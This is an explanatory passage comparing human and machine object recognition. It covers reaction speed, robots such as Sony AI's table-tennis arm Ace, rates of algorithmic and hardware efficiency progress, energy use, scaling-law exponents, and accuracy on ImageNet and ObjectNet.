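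*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025) measured how recognition improves when people get more time. It tested 148 people online with photographs from 16 categories, including bears, boats, clocks and ovens. A beep sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the photograph appeared, and people had to click one of 16 buttons as close to the beep as they could. The deadline stayed the same throughout a block of trials, which matters because people who choose their own pace spend longer on hard pictures, and this can make slow answers look worse than fast ones.

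Accuracy rose steadily with the deadline and was highest when people had no deadline. At 500 ms it was close to chance, as Subramanian and colleagues had intended. By their account, the retina takes about 70 ms, and planning and making the click takes several hundred more, depending on how many options there are and how far the hand has to travel. These steps use up most of the 500 ms, so the low accuracy at that deadline doesn't mean that people need more than half a second to recognise a bear.

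Standard neural networks have no equivalent of the deadline. They run an image through every layer and produce one answer at the end, so stopping one halfway gives no rough answer. A faster chip produces the same answer sooner, with no change in accuracy. The time in milliseconds therefore measures the chip and the software more than the network.

To get a comparable curve, Subramanian and colleagues used four types of network that can answer at several points. Two have extra exits partway through the layers, one runs the same layers repeatedly, and one passes partial results forward before earlier layers have finished. As a stand-in for time, they counted exits, cycles or outputs, which rose roughly in line with the number of floating-point operations. They allowed any linear relation between this count and human milliseconds, with one number for speed and another for a fixed delay, the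 same division into V and F as in the conveyor belt example.

The network that passes partial results forward came closest to the human curve, probably in part because its training tolerated errors in early answers. The repeating network, which researchers often favour as a model of human vision, did worst. None of the networks adjusted its speed as smoothly as people do. People can answer hastily when a driver is about to brake and carefully when the same driver is waiting at a red light, but most recognition programs can do only one or the other.

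### Cameras that report only change

Engineers who need a fast response have often gained more by reducing computation than by buying a faster chip. An event camera helps because each of its pixels sends a signal only when its brightness changes. The camera therefore sends much less data when little in the scene is moving, and the system doesn't have to wait for the next frame. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that these signals have a precision of less than a millisecond.

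In 2026 a Chinese-led team applied a similar idea with an unusual kind of transistor, and Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) announced a system that sees motion faster than people. The system speeds up optical flow, the calculation of how fast and in what direction each part of an image is moving. *Neuromorphic spatiotemporal optical flow* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports as a baseline that calculating optical flow and picking out the objects in a 1920 by 1080 image can take more than 600 ms on a V100, about four times the 150 ms it uses for humans.

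The hardware finds the parts of the scene where motion is worth calculating. An ordinary camera supplies the images, and a circuit measures how much the brightness of each region has changed since the previous image. A large change sends a negative voltage pulse to that region's transistor, which makes it conduct more current, while a small change sends a positive pulse, which makes it conduct less. Each transistor holds its state afterwards, so the array of transistors is a small map of where things have moved. Marking those regions takes 1 to 2 ms, and an ordinary optical flow program then processes only them.

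The array had only 16 transistors, in a 4 by 4 grid. For an 800 by 800 image from a car, each transistor covered 200 by 200 pixels. Wang and colleagues tested the system on footage from cars, drones, robot arms and table tennis, on which it had to predict motion, outline objects or track them. They simulated the array for the small drone, table tennis and grasping tests.

Processing took an average of 26 percent of the original time across 33 combinations of task and program, making it nearly four times as fast. The results ranged from under 5 percent to 58 percent. With two of the three programs, every task took less than 40 ms. In the car, the average saving of about 0.2 seconds would shorten the stopping distance by 4.4 metres at 80 kilometres an hour.

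Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeat in the published version of *Ultrafast visual perception beyond human capabilities enabled by motion analysis* that the transistors respond in about 0.1 ms. But the system's total time depends mainly on the optical flow program that runs afterwards. For two of the programs tested in detail, the time rose linearly with the share of the image they still had to process. If nearly everything in a scene moved, they could skip little of it. Transistors ten times as fast would save at most a millisecond or two.

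"Beyond human" also needs qualification. The 150 ms for people includes the time taken by the eye, while the machine's time starts after the camera has delivered an image. The V100 was also an old chip by 2026. An H100 has about eight times its peak speed, which would cut 0.6 seconds to 75 ms if the whole task sped up in proportion, or to about 230 ms if 30 percent of the time stayed fixed. So a newer chip might or might not have beaten the human time without special transistors, depending on how much of the work it could speed up. According to Nature Asia, the system still needs testing in a wider range of environments.

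### Robots that play against people

Sport gives a fairer comparison, because the person and the machine both have to see, decide and move. In table tennis the ball can travel faster than 20 metres a second, and players often have less than half a second between shots.

*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot arm that Sony AI built to play table tennis. Nine ordinary cameras around the court each take 200 images a second, and the system locates the ball 10.2 ms after each set of images. Choosing a movement takes another 5 ms, and the joints follow their commands with a delay of under 5 ms. The total of about 20 ms is consistent with the 20.2 ms that Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives for the whole system, compared with roughly 230 ms for elite players.

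But Ace makes a new decision only every 32 ms, so it can't respond to something that happens just after one decision until the next. On one shot the ball clipped the net, and Dürr and colleagues compared the robot's movement with a simulation in which the ball just missed the net. The two movements began to differ 49 ms after the contact. This fits a 20 ms delay plus most of one 32 ms interval, and is still only about a fifth of the human figure.

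Faster processors account for only part of this speed. Each of the nine cameras has its own chip, which finds the pixels that may belong to the ball and sends a compressed outline instead of the whole image. Three event cameras with movable mirrors follow the ball and measure its spin from the logo printed on it. On average they supply 11.3 million events a second, while one ordinary camera takes about 311 million pixel readings a second.

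Ace's spin measurement is also closer than most programs to what people do under time pressure. Ace starts its stroke using a neural network's quick estimate, based on events collected over 15 ms, and switches to a more accurate estimate from a slower method when that is ready.

In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had all trained for more than ten years. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one of the seven games. Sony AI has since improved the robot and reports a first victory over a professional, though its chief scientist, Peter Stone, said some people are still better than Ace.

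With a tenfold advantage in reaction time, Ace was thus roughly an even match for very good amateurs. At 20 metres a second, a ball that didn't slow down would cover 4.6 metres in the 230 ms a player takes to react, well over the length of the table. People can return such shots because they watch how the opponent moves and start to prepare before the ball is in the air, whereas Ace begins its calculation when the opponent hits the ball. A comparison of reaction times leaves out this prediction, which makes up for much of the delay in human reactions.

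Ace also has an easier recognition problem than a person walking down a street. It looks for one kind of ball, under even light, with cameras in fixed positions all around the court. The same is true of the humanoid robot that rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing in August 2026. It had no cameras of its own and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). The rally was an exhibition, so it is weaker evidence than a match with umpires.

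In 2023 Swift, a University of Zurich racing drone with an onboard camera, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its delay from sensing to command was about 40 ms, compared with about 220 ms for expert pilots, even though its camera took only 30 images a second. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single forward-facing camera, beat human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. Dürr and colleagues point out that in drone racing, unlike in table tennis, the surroundings stay still and an opponent's actions have little effect. Even so, these drones and Ace establish the narrow point that a machine can see and respond faster than a person.

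### Where the extra speed goes

Most recognition tasks don't need an answer in 20 ms, and developers have tended to follow Gustafson and make the task bigger. The network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012 had eight layers and used about 0.7 billion multiplications per picture. The 2015 winner had 152 layers and used about 11 billion, roughly 16 times as many, and made far fewer errors. GPU speed per dollar grew only about 2.3-fold over those three years, at the rate Epoch AI measured of one doubling every 2.46 years. If the time per picture grew in line with the number of operations, it would have risen about sevenfold for a buyer with a fixed budget who always ran the latest winner. The extra layers also run in sequence, which is the kind of growth that parallel chips handle worst.

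Anyone who picks a program today has the same choice. Wang and colleagues, for example, recommend the oldest of their three optical flow programs for undemanding work. Where accuracy matters more, they recommend the other two, which are neural networks and need more computation.

Many multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can make them more accurate on difficult images. But each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't write them all at once, and the chip has to read the weights again for each one. The 20-billion-weight model from the memory example takes 12 seconds to write 1,000 tokens about a photograph. That is about 80 times as long as the 150 ms it takes for signals in a person's brain to begin to separate pictures of animals from other pictures.

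Batching lowers the cost of serving each user of such a model but does not shorten the wait. Up to about 300 users could share each reading of the weights before arithmetic became the limit, if the chip had room for each user's data. Throughput would rise about 300-fold, but each user would still wait 12 seconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the wait to six seconds, unless the developer used the gain to run a model twice the size.

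## How algorithms change the amount of computation recognition needs

A better algorithm can speed up recognition as a faster chip does, by getting the same answer with fewer operations. So far, the crossing formula has relied on the assumption that a machine needs as many operations as the brain for the same task. That can't be true of all recognition programs, because equally accurate programs can need very different numbers of operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012, needed 18 times as many operations per picture as ShuffleNet, which matched its accuracy five years later.

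### Two growth rates in one formula

Let e be the number of operations a machine needs for a task, divided by the number the brain needs. The machine must then reach a speed of e × R instead of R, so the computing gap becomes e × G:

years to crossing = T × log₂(e × G)

Nobody knows the value of e, because estimates of how much computing the brain does differ by factors of thousands. But the brain's computing doesn't change when a program improves, so a program that does the same job with half the operations halves e. Engineers can measure that change by comparing the two programs, without an estimate for the brain.

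Suppose e halves every T(algorithms) years while the speed of the machine doubles every T(hardware) years. After t years, faster chips have closed the gap by a factor of 2^(t/T(hardware)) and better algorithms by 2^(t/T(algorithms)). These factors multiply, so the exponents add:

1/T = 1/T(hardware) + 1/T(algorithms)

As an example, take a factory computer that runs at a tenth of the speed the brain needs to inspect a part, with a program that uses 100 times as many operations as the brain. Then G is 10, e is 100, and the whole gap is 1,000, or about ten doublings. If hardware doubles every 24 months and the program never improves, the wait is 20 years. If better algorithms also halve the operations every 16 months, then:

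1/T = 1/24 + 1/16 = 5/48, so T = 9.6 months

Ten doublings now take eight years. By then the computer is 16 times as fast and the program needs 1/64 of the operations.

If chips stopped improving, better algorithms alone would close this gap in a little over 13 years. This assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of progress in chips, but there is evidence that they don't.

### Measurements from image recognition

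Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet had the correct category among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the pictures. They trained the later networks from publicly available code and stopped each one when it reached that score. To calculate the computation used, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures the network had processed.

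Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's level fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of computation by a factor of 11 over the same period. Together, the two improvements would have made training to that level about 480 times cheaper.

Hernandez and Brown also split the saving into two parts, one from needing fewer passes through the training pictures and the other from using fewer operations on each pass.

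| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from fewer operations per pass | Total saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more operations per pass than AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still came out ahead.

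The factor of 44 depends on choices in the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks adjusted their learning rate, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

The accuracy level chosen for the comparison matters even more. An old network can reach a low level with some extra computation, which makes algorithms look unimportant. It might never reach a high level, however much computation it uses, and then nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that the rate Hernandez and Brown found could vary about tenfold depending on this choice.

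To avoid choosing a single accuracy level, one study fitted a statistical model to the published results of many networks, starting from an earlier dataset of 124. The model relates accuracy on ImageNet to training compute, the number of training pictures and the year. If later networks do better with the same compute and pictures, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

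With hardware doubling every 24 months, nine months gives a combined T of about 6.5 months. The ends of the interval give 3.4 and 12.2 months, so the factory in the example would wait between three and ten years. Even the longest wait is half as long as with hardware alone.

### Computation for training and for use

Both studies measured training compute, whereas Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for inference. If training takes 44 times less compute, a company can build its program sooner or for less money, but the camera on the production line may need as many operations per picture as before.

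The table shows how far apart the two can be. EfficientNet-B0 owes most of its factor of 44 to learning in fewer passes, which saves nothing once the network is in use. It needs about half as many operations per picture as AlexNet. (That understates its progress, because a fully trained EfficientNet-B0 is much more accurate.)

Hernandez and Brown also compared inference compute. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with an eighteenth of the operations after five years, which means the operations needed halved every 15 months. EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50, a more accurate network than AlexNet, with a tenth of the operations after three and a half years, a halving every 13 months. Inference efficiency may therefore have improved about as fast as training efficiency, but they had far fewer data points for inference.

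If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 15 months and hardware doubles every 24, T in Moravec's forecast falls to about nine months. His 17.6 doublings would then take 13 or 14 years instead of 35, but only if algorithms became about 1,800 times more efficient in that time, which is 100 times the gain that ShuffleNet achieved.

Savings on a fixed task also run out eventually. AlexNet used about 0.7 billion multiplications per picture, and ShuffleNet's saving reduces that to roughly 40 million. A typical input picture, with 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, contains about 150,000 numbers. A program that uses each number at least once needs at least that many operations, so the 40 million can be halved only about eight more times.

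*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, uses prices to estimate how quickly language models have become more efficient at inference. They looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps the profit on those low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The adjusted prices fell by about a factor of three a year, halving every seven to eight months. This estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

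### Gains that appear only at large scale

Work on language models gives the best evidence that hardware and algorithms are not independent, although the combined formula treats them as if they were. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the statistical approach to more than 200 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

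In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that factor. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older design, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. Even with generous allowances for inventions they hadn't tested, the total saving stayed below 100-fold.

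Experiments with models of different sizes then found most of the missing gain. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process a whole passage in parallel during training. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

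Such growth follows if the two designs improve with compute at different rates. Suppose that the avoidable error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs more compute by a factor of:

gain = K × C^(b/a − 1)

Here K is a constant. If b is 1.3 times a, every tenfold increase in training compute doubles the gain, even without new inventions. If compute stops growing, the gain stops growing too. T(algorithms) therefore depends partly on how fast compute grows, so a hardware slowdown lengthens both terms of the combined formula.

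The measurements of Gundlach and colleagues, extended to the training budgets of 2023, account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Two changes whose benefit depends on scale produce 88 percent of that gain, measured in doublings: the move to transformers, and a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. A laboratory with a fixed, modest budget has therefore gained much less than the factor of 22,000 from new algorithms.

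These experiments used text, and recognition might be different, but there is at least one similar case in vision. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy modernised a network that read handwritten digits in 1989. Newer training methods cut its errors by more than half without any additional compute or data. When Karpathy replaced the network with a miniature vision transformer that used the same amount of compute, the result was poor. So of these two advances, only the training methods would have helped in 1989.

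### Replies in 2026

Anson Ho, who led the language model study, found the evidence for dependence on scale suggestive but not decisive. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusion concerns models trained with about 10²³. If the rate at which the gain grows changes with scale, extrapolating that far could be badly wrong. Ho also points out that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily.

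Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a direct test of that idea. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. They warn that small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. They think research on model design mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. This ties algorithms to hardware in a different way from the one Gundlach and colleagues propose.

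Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest this was because researchers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well with little compute, and might find them. The past dependence on scale would then be a poor guide to a future in which chips stop improving. This is plausible, but it can't be tested yet because no such period has occurred.

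The rate is also very uncertain. Ho's best guess for language models, including the later stages of training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. That range puts T(algorithms) in the crossing formula between about 2 and 12 months. Tadepalli (2026) likewise notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

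### Two vision models of the same size

Another way to look for progress in software is to compare models of the same size. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has published two such models that read text and images, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. According to Qwen's model card, the older model scored 28.9 on BabyVision, a test of visual tasks that young children can do, and the newer one scored 65.7.

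Each model has 27 billion weights. A copy of the older model's card, *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*, lists the same 64 layers as the newer model, with the same arrangement and widths. The two therefore do about the same amount of arithmetic per token, and the higher score didn't come from a larger network.

The newer model's improvement may still have come from more computation. Qwen doesn't give either model's training compute or data, so the newer one may have trained for longer or on more pictures like those in the test. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the model card doesn't give token counts, so the newer one may also have used more tokens.

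Other results suggest that the jump is specific to this test. On RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday photographs, the score rose only from 84.1 to 85.9. Roboflow's *Qwen3.6 27B vs Qwen3.8 27B* compared the models on four other vision tasks and saw the average score rise from 67.1 to 69.5 percent. On those tasks the newer model took 18 seconds per picture and the older one took 42, so the gain there didn't come from taking longer.

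Qwen3.6's score may also be unusually low, since LLM Stats' *BabyVision* lists its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, at 44.6. Either Qwen3.6 was worse at these tasks, or the testers used different settings. Measured from 44.6, the improvement is 21 points instead of 37, which is still large for a network of fixed size. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms and how much from more training or better data.

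### Whether hardware or algorithms lead

Forecasters need to know how algorithms depend on hardware, if they do. Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of progress implies that someone finds the right methods soon after computers become fast enough to run them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers first tried to build their own understanding into their programs, for example by writing vision programs that detect edges. This helped for a while, but as computers became cheaper, those programs were overtaken by general methods that could use more computation, such as search and learning. On this account, the best algorithm at any given time is the one that can make good use of the next generation of hardware.

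In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers had the main parts of today's image recognition networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became popular only around 2012, after researchers began to run them on gaming GPUs. Ideas that don't suit GPUs may need different chips to succeed, and few people test them before those chips exist.

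GoogLeNet is a small example of hardware influencing the design of an algorithm. Its designers had theoretical reasons to think that a network with most of its connections missing would be more efficient. But chips are much better at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so the designers looked for a compromise that kept some of the benefit while still using full blocks, according to Hernandez and Brown.

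Sutton and Hooker can both be right, because cheap computation may be why learning beats hand-written rules, while the type of chip may determine which kind of learning succeeds. If GPUs stop improving, Sutton's argument implies that progress in algorithms should slow as well, but Hooker's leaves open the possibility that a different kind of chip would make neglected, more efficient methods practical.

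Chess lets researchers measure how much hardware and software each contribute, because old programs can still play against new ones. In 2013, Katja Grace estimated how much playing strength each doubling of computer speed adds, and credited software with the remaining improvement. Across chess and several other fields, she found that software contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Grace thought these figures were probably optimistic, since people tend to measure fields that are making progress. A 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, held processor speed fixed and found hardware about twice as important as software in the history of computer chess.

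Adamczewski's result attributes a third of the progress in chess to software, which is the bottom of Grace's range. Playing strength rises roughly with the logarithm of speed, so the same shares apply to the doublings. With software's share at a third, T(algorithms) in the combined formula is twice T(hardware), and T is two-thirds of T(hardware). A forecaster who looked only at chips would have expected the progress to take 1.5 times as long as it did. In Hernandez and Brown's measurements of vision, software contributed about 60 percent of the doublings, so image recognition relied more on better algorithms than chess did.

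In other fields, the amount of improvement from algorithms varies widely. Ho and colleagues describe a contest between programs that solve logic puzzles, in which new programs on 20-year-old computers solved about as many puzzles as old programs on new computers. By contrast, a survey of algorithms from 57 textbooks, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found little or no improvement for about half of the problems it covered.

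These comparisons measure how well an algorithm runs on old hardware, but not whether anyone would have invented it using that hardware. The programmers who wrote the new puzzle solvers tested their ideas on fast modern machines, and might have needed decades to find the same methods on the old ones. So some of the improvement attributed to software in these comparisons may also depend on faster hardware.

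### Energy and examples

Efficiency can also be measured in operations per unit of energy. An H100 draws about 700 watts, against the brain's 20. At its peak, an H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, so by that estimate the brain is 35 times more energy-efficient. But this ratio depends on how much computation the brain does, which is uncertain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ operations a second, the H100 is already about three times more efficient, and if the brain does 10¹⁷, the brain is 3,500 times more efficient.

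The energy used for a particular task doesn't depend on that estimate. A whole brain uses 3 joules in the 150 milliseconds it takes to start telling pictures of animals from other pictures. An H100 that labels a small batch of pictures in under a millisecond uses less than 0.7 joules, not counting the camera or the rest of the computer. A large model that reasons about a photograph for 12 seconds uses about 8,400 joules if it serves one user, while a brain uses 240 in the same time. If 300 users shared the chip, the model would use 28 joules for each of them. So a machine can already use less energy than a brain for simple labelling, but how it compares on harder questions depends largely on how many people share the chip.

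Training uses far more energy. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At an H100's peak efficiency, that many operations would take about 19 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, less than one five-thousandth as much. But a company can copy a trained model onto any number of machines, whereas every person has to learn to see.

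People also seem to need far fewer examples. ImageNet's standard training set has 1.28 million pictures, about 1,280 for each category, while a child can often recognise a new kind of animal after seeing one or two. Better algorithms have reduced the number of examples needed less than the amount of computation. EfficientNet-B0 reached AlexNet's accuracy after about four passes through the training pictures instead of 90, but it still needed all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu found that newer vision algorithms used compute more efficiently, but they found no clear improvement in the use of data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) also doubts that AI models in general have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data.

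But comparing 1,280 pictures with one or two overstates how efficiently people learn. At ten images a second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees as many images as ImageNet contains in about three days. Most are nearly identical to the one before, and nobody labels them, but the child learns from them what objects look like from different sides and in different light. A two-year-old seeing a giraffe for the first time has already had hundreds of millions of images to learn from.

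A program can also benefit from earlier training. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues showed people one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and asked them to find the same character among 20 others. People were wrong 4.5 percent of the time. A program that built characters out of pen strokes and had been trained on 30 other alphabets was wrong 3.3 percent of the time. An ordinary neural network of the period made several times as many errors.

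Faster chips don't provide more training examples, so a factory that has only 20 photographs of a new kind of crack needs a program that has already learned from other images what cracks and surfaces look like.

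## How accurate machines are compared with people, and what extra computation adds

Faster chips and more efficient programs let a machine do more computation on each picture or answer sooner, but a factory that wants to miss fewer cracked parts also needs more accurate answers. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that speed alone doesn't bring more intelligence. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, an idea he adapted from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

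Walsh is right about an unchanged program, but developers who get more computation usually train a larger network on more pictures or let a model reason for longer. The comparison with the dog doesn't settle how much accuracy the extra computation adds, so we have to measure it.

Running the same program several times and taking the most common answer can reduce random errors, but not systematic ones. Suppose an inspection program labels parts "cracked" or "sound" and is right 60 percent of the time. If each run has an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority answer is right about 65 percent of the time with three runs and about 98 percent with 101. But if the program always gets the same 40 percent of parts wrong, perhaps because it mistakes scratches for cracks, more runs won't improve its accuracy.

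### The power law for errors

When researchers train larger networks on more data, the error rate usually falls along a curve called a power law:

error = a × C^(−α)

If a model's error is aC^(−α), where C is the training compute, a is a constant and α determines how steeply the error falls, then halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the computation. That is about 10 times if α is 0.3 and 1,024 times if α is 0.1. If computation doubles every T years, the error halves every T/α years. Epoch AI's figure for the doubling time of AI chip performance per dollar is 1.7 years, so at that rate, with α at 0.1, halving the error takes 17 years.

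In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues used results from more than 1,000 papers to estimate the exponent for several fields. For ImageNet, computation had grown with roughly the ninth power of the improvement in performance, so α is about 0.11 and halving the error takes about 500 times the computation. The networks differed in design as well as computation, so this exponent describes the progress of a whole field and may not apply to any one design.

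Later studies trained similar networks at many sizes. In 2021 Zhai and colleagues at Google found an exponent of about 0.35 for vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, though their curve levelled off at an error of about 9 percent. In 2022 Cherti and colleagues compared two families of models that learn from captioned pictures and then sort ImageNet photographs without further training. The exponent was about 0.16 for OpenAI's models and about 0.11 for models trained on a public collection of pictures. The two families used the same designs and similar training procedures, so Cherti and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data.

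The table converts these exponents into years. Its last column also includes better algorithms, assuming that the required computation halves every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for vision.

| Exponent (α) | Where it comes from | Computation needed to halve the error | Years, better chips only | Years, better chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Zhai and colleagues | 7 times | 5 | 2 |
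| 0.3 | Illustration | 10 times | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.16 | OpenAI's models, in Cherti and colleagues | 76 times | 11 | 5 |
| 0.11 | Thompson and colleagues; public data, in Cherti and colleagues | About 500 times | 15 | 7 |
| 0.1 | Illustration | 1,024 times | 17 | 7.5 |

A buyer with a fixed budget could therefore wait two to 17 years for the number of mistakes to halve. A company with enough data could halve it immediately by spending 500 times as much.

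### Limits from data and labels

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out a fuller version of the law, which separates the size of a network from the amount of data. It applies to training loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the right answers:

loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is a floor that remains however large N and D become. Here α is the exponent for network size and β is the exponent for data. If a factory has only 10,000 labelled pictures, the last term is fixed, and a larger network can reduce only the middle term.

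Because of the floor, the last improvements take much more computation. Suppose a program has an error rate of 12 percent, and 4 points of that can't be removed. Reaching 6 percent means halving the removable part twice, from 8 points to 2, which takes about 100 times the original computation if α is 0.3. Reaching 5 percent takes about 1,000 times the original amount. Lu concludes that steady progress along such a curve requires chips, algorithms and systems whose efficiency keeps doubling.

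Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the test itself. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) reexamined an earlier experiment in which people sorted 3,259 clear ImageNet photographs. Of these, 788 were misclassified by at least one person, but at least 74 of the 788 had ambiguous labels, so those answers may not have been wrong. Qwen also had to correct wrong reference answers in two of the newer image tests it used for its 2026 models. When a person and a machine both score in the high nineties, a difference of a point or two may therefore reflect problems with the labels more than a difference in ability.

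### Naming everyday objects

ImageNet photographs also tend to show objects from typical angles and against typical backgrounds, which helps a network that has learned to associate, say, plates with tables. ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 pictures, avoids this by showing household objects in odd positions and places. Networks that are about 70 percent accurate on ImageNet have been only about 30 percent accurate on ObjectNet.

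Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used ObjectNet to compare people and networks under similar conditions. They showed 25 people 600 pictures from ten categories. Each picture appeared for 50 or 200 milliseconds, followed by a pink pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. People then chose one of the ten category names, with no time limit. They were right 86 percent of the time when they saw the picture for 50 milliseconds and 92 percent when they saw it for 200.

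Most of the networks had extra training on these categories. CoCa, a model that learns from pictures paired with text, was given only the category names. It still matched people at 200 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds it scored higher, though the statistical evidence for a real difference was weak. The older networks did worse than people at both durations.

These averages depend on which objects are in the test. Kul and Wills chose three categories that were easy for older networks (drill, plunger and safety pin), three that were hard (basket, plate and vase), and four in between. All the networks scored higher than people on the easy categories at 50 milliseconds. People were generally well ahead on the hard ones, although CoCa beat them on baskets. Plates are hard for networks because a plate's outline changes from a circle to a thin strip as it tilts. People may do better because they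 recognise its three-dimensional shape.

In a second experiment, people typed whatever name came to mind. The networks can't do that, so they chose from the 1,000 ImageNet categories without extra training. Some pictures showed the whole scene and others showed only the object.

| | Object cut out | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| People, 50 milliseconds | 83% | 71% |
| People, as long as they liked | 96% | 94% |
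| CoCa, the best network | 75% | 70% |

CoCa was less accurate than people who had time to look, by 24 points on whole pictures. After a 50-millisecond glimpse, people were ahead only when they saw the object by itself. The one-point difference on whole pictures could easily be chance. The choice of pictures also favoured people, because Kul and Wills used only pictures that eight volunteers had all named the same way.

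A third experiment used whole pictures from the same set and returned to multiple choice, with nine names. The 398 participants averaged 86 percent, and CoCa scored higher. CoCa's score rose from 70 percent to more than 86 because it had nine possible answers instead of 1,000, with no change to its size or training. A claim that machines match people at recognising objects therefore means little without the number of possible answers and the time people had to look.

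### Different mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80 percent of pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64 percent and both are wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent and κ is 0. If they are wrong on exactly the same pictures, κ is 1. At a κ of 0.4, they agree on about 81 percent, and the network also gets wrong roughly half of the pictures that the person gets wrong.

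Earlier experiments had found a κ of about 0.4 between people and networks when people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. One explanation was that the brain at first processes a picture much as a network does, and diverges later, when memory and feedback between brain areas begin to contribute. If so, people should resemble networks more closely when they have less time.

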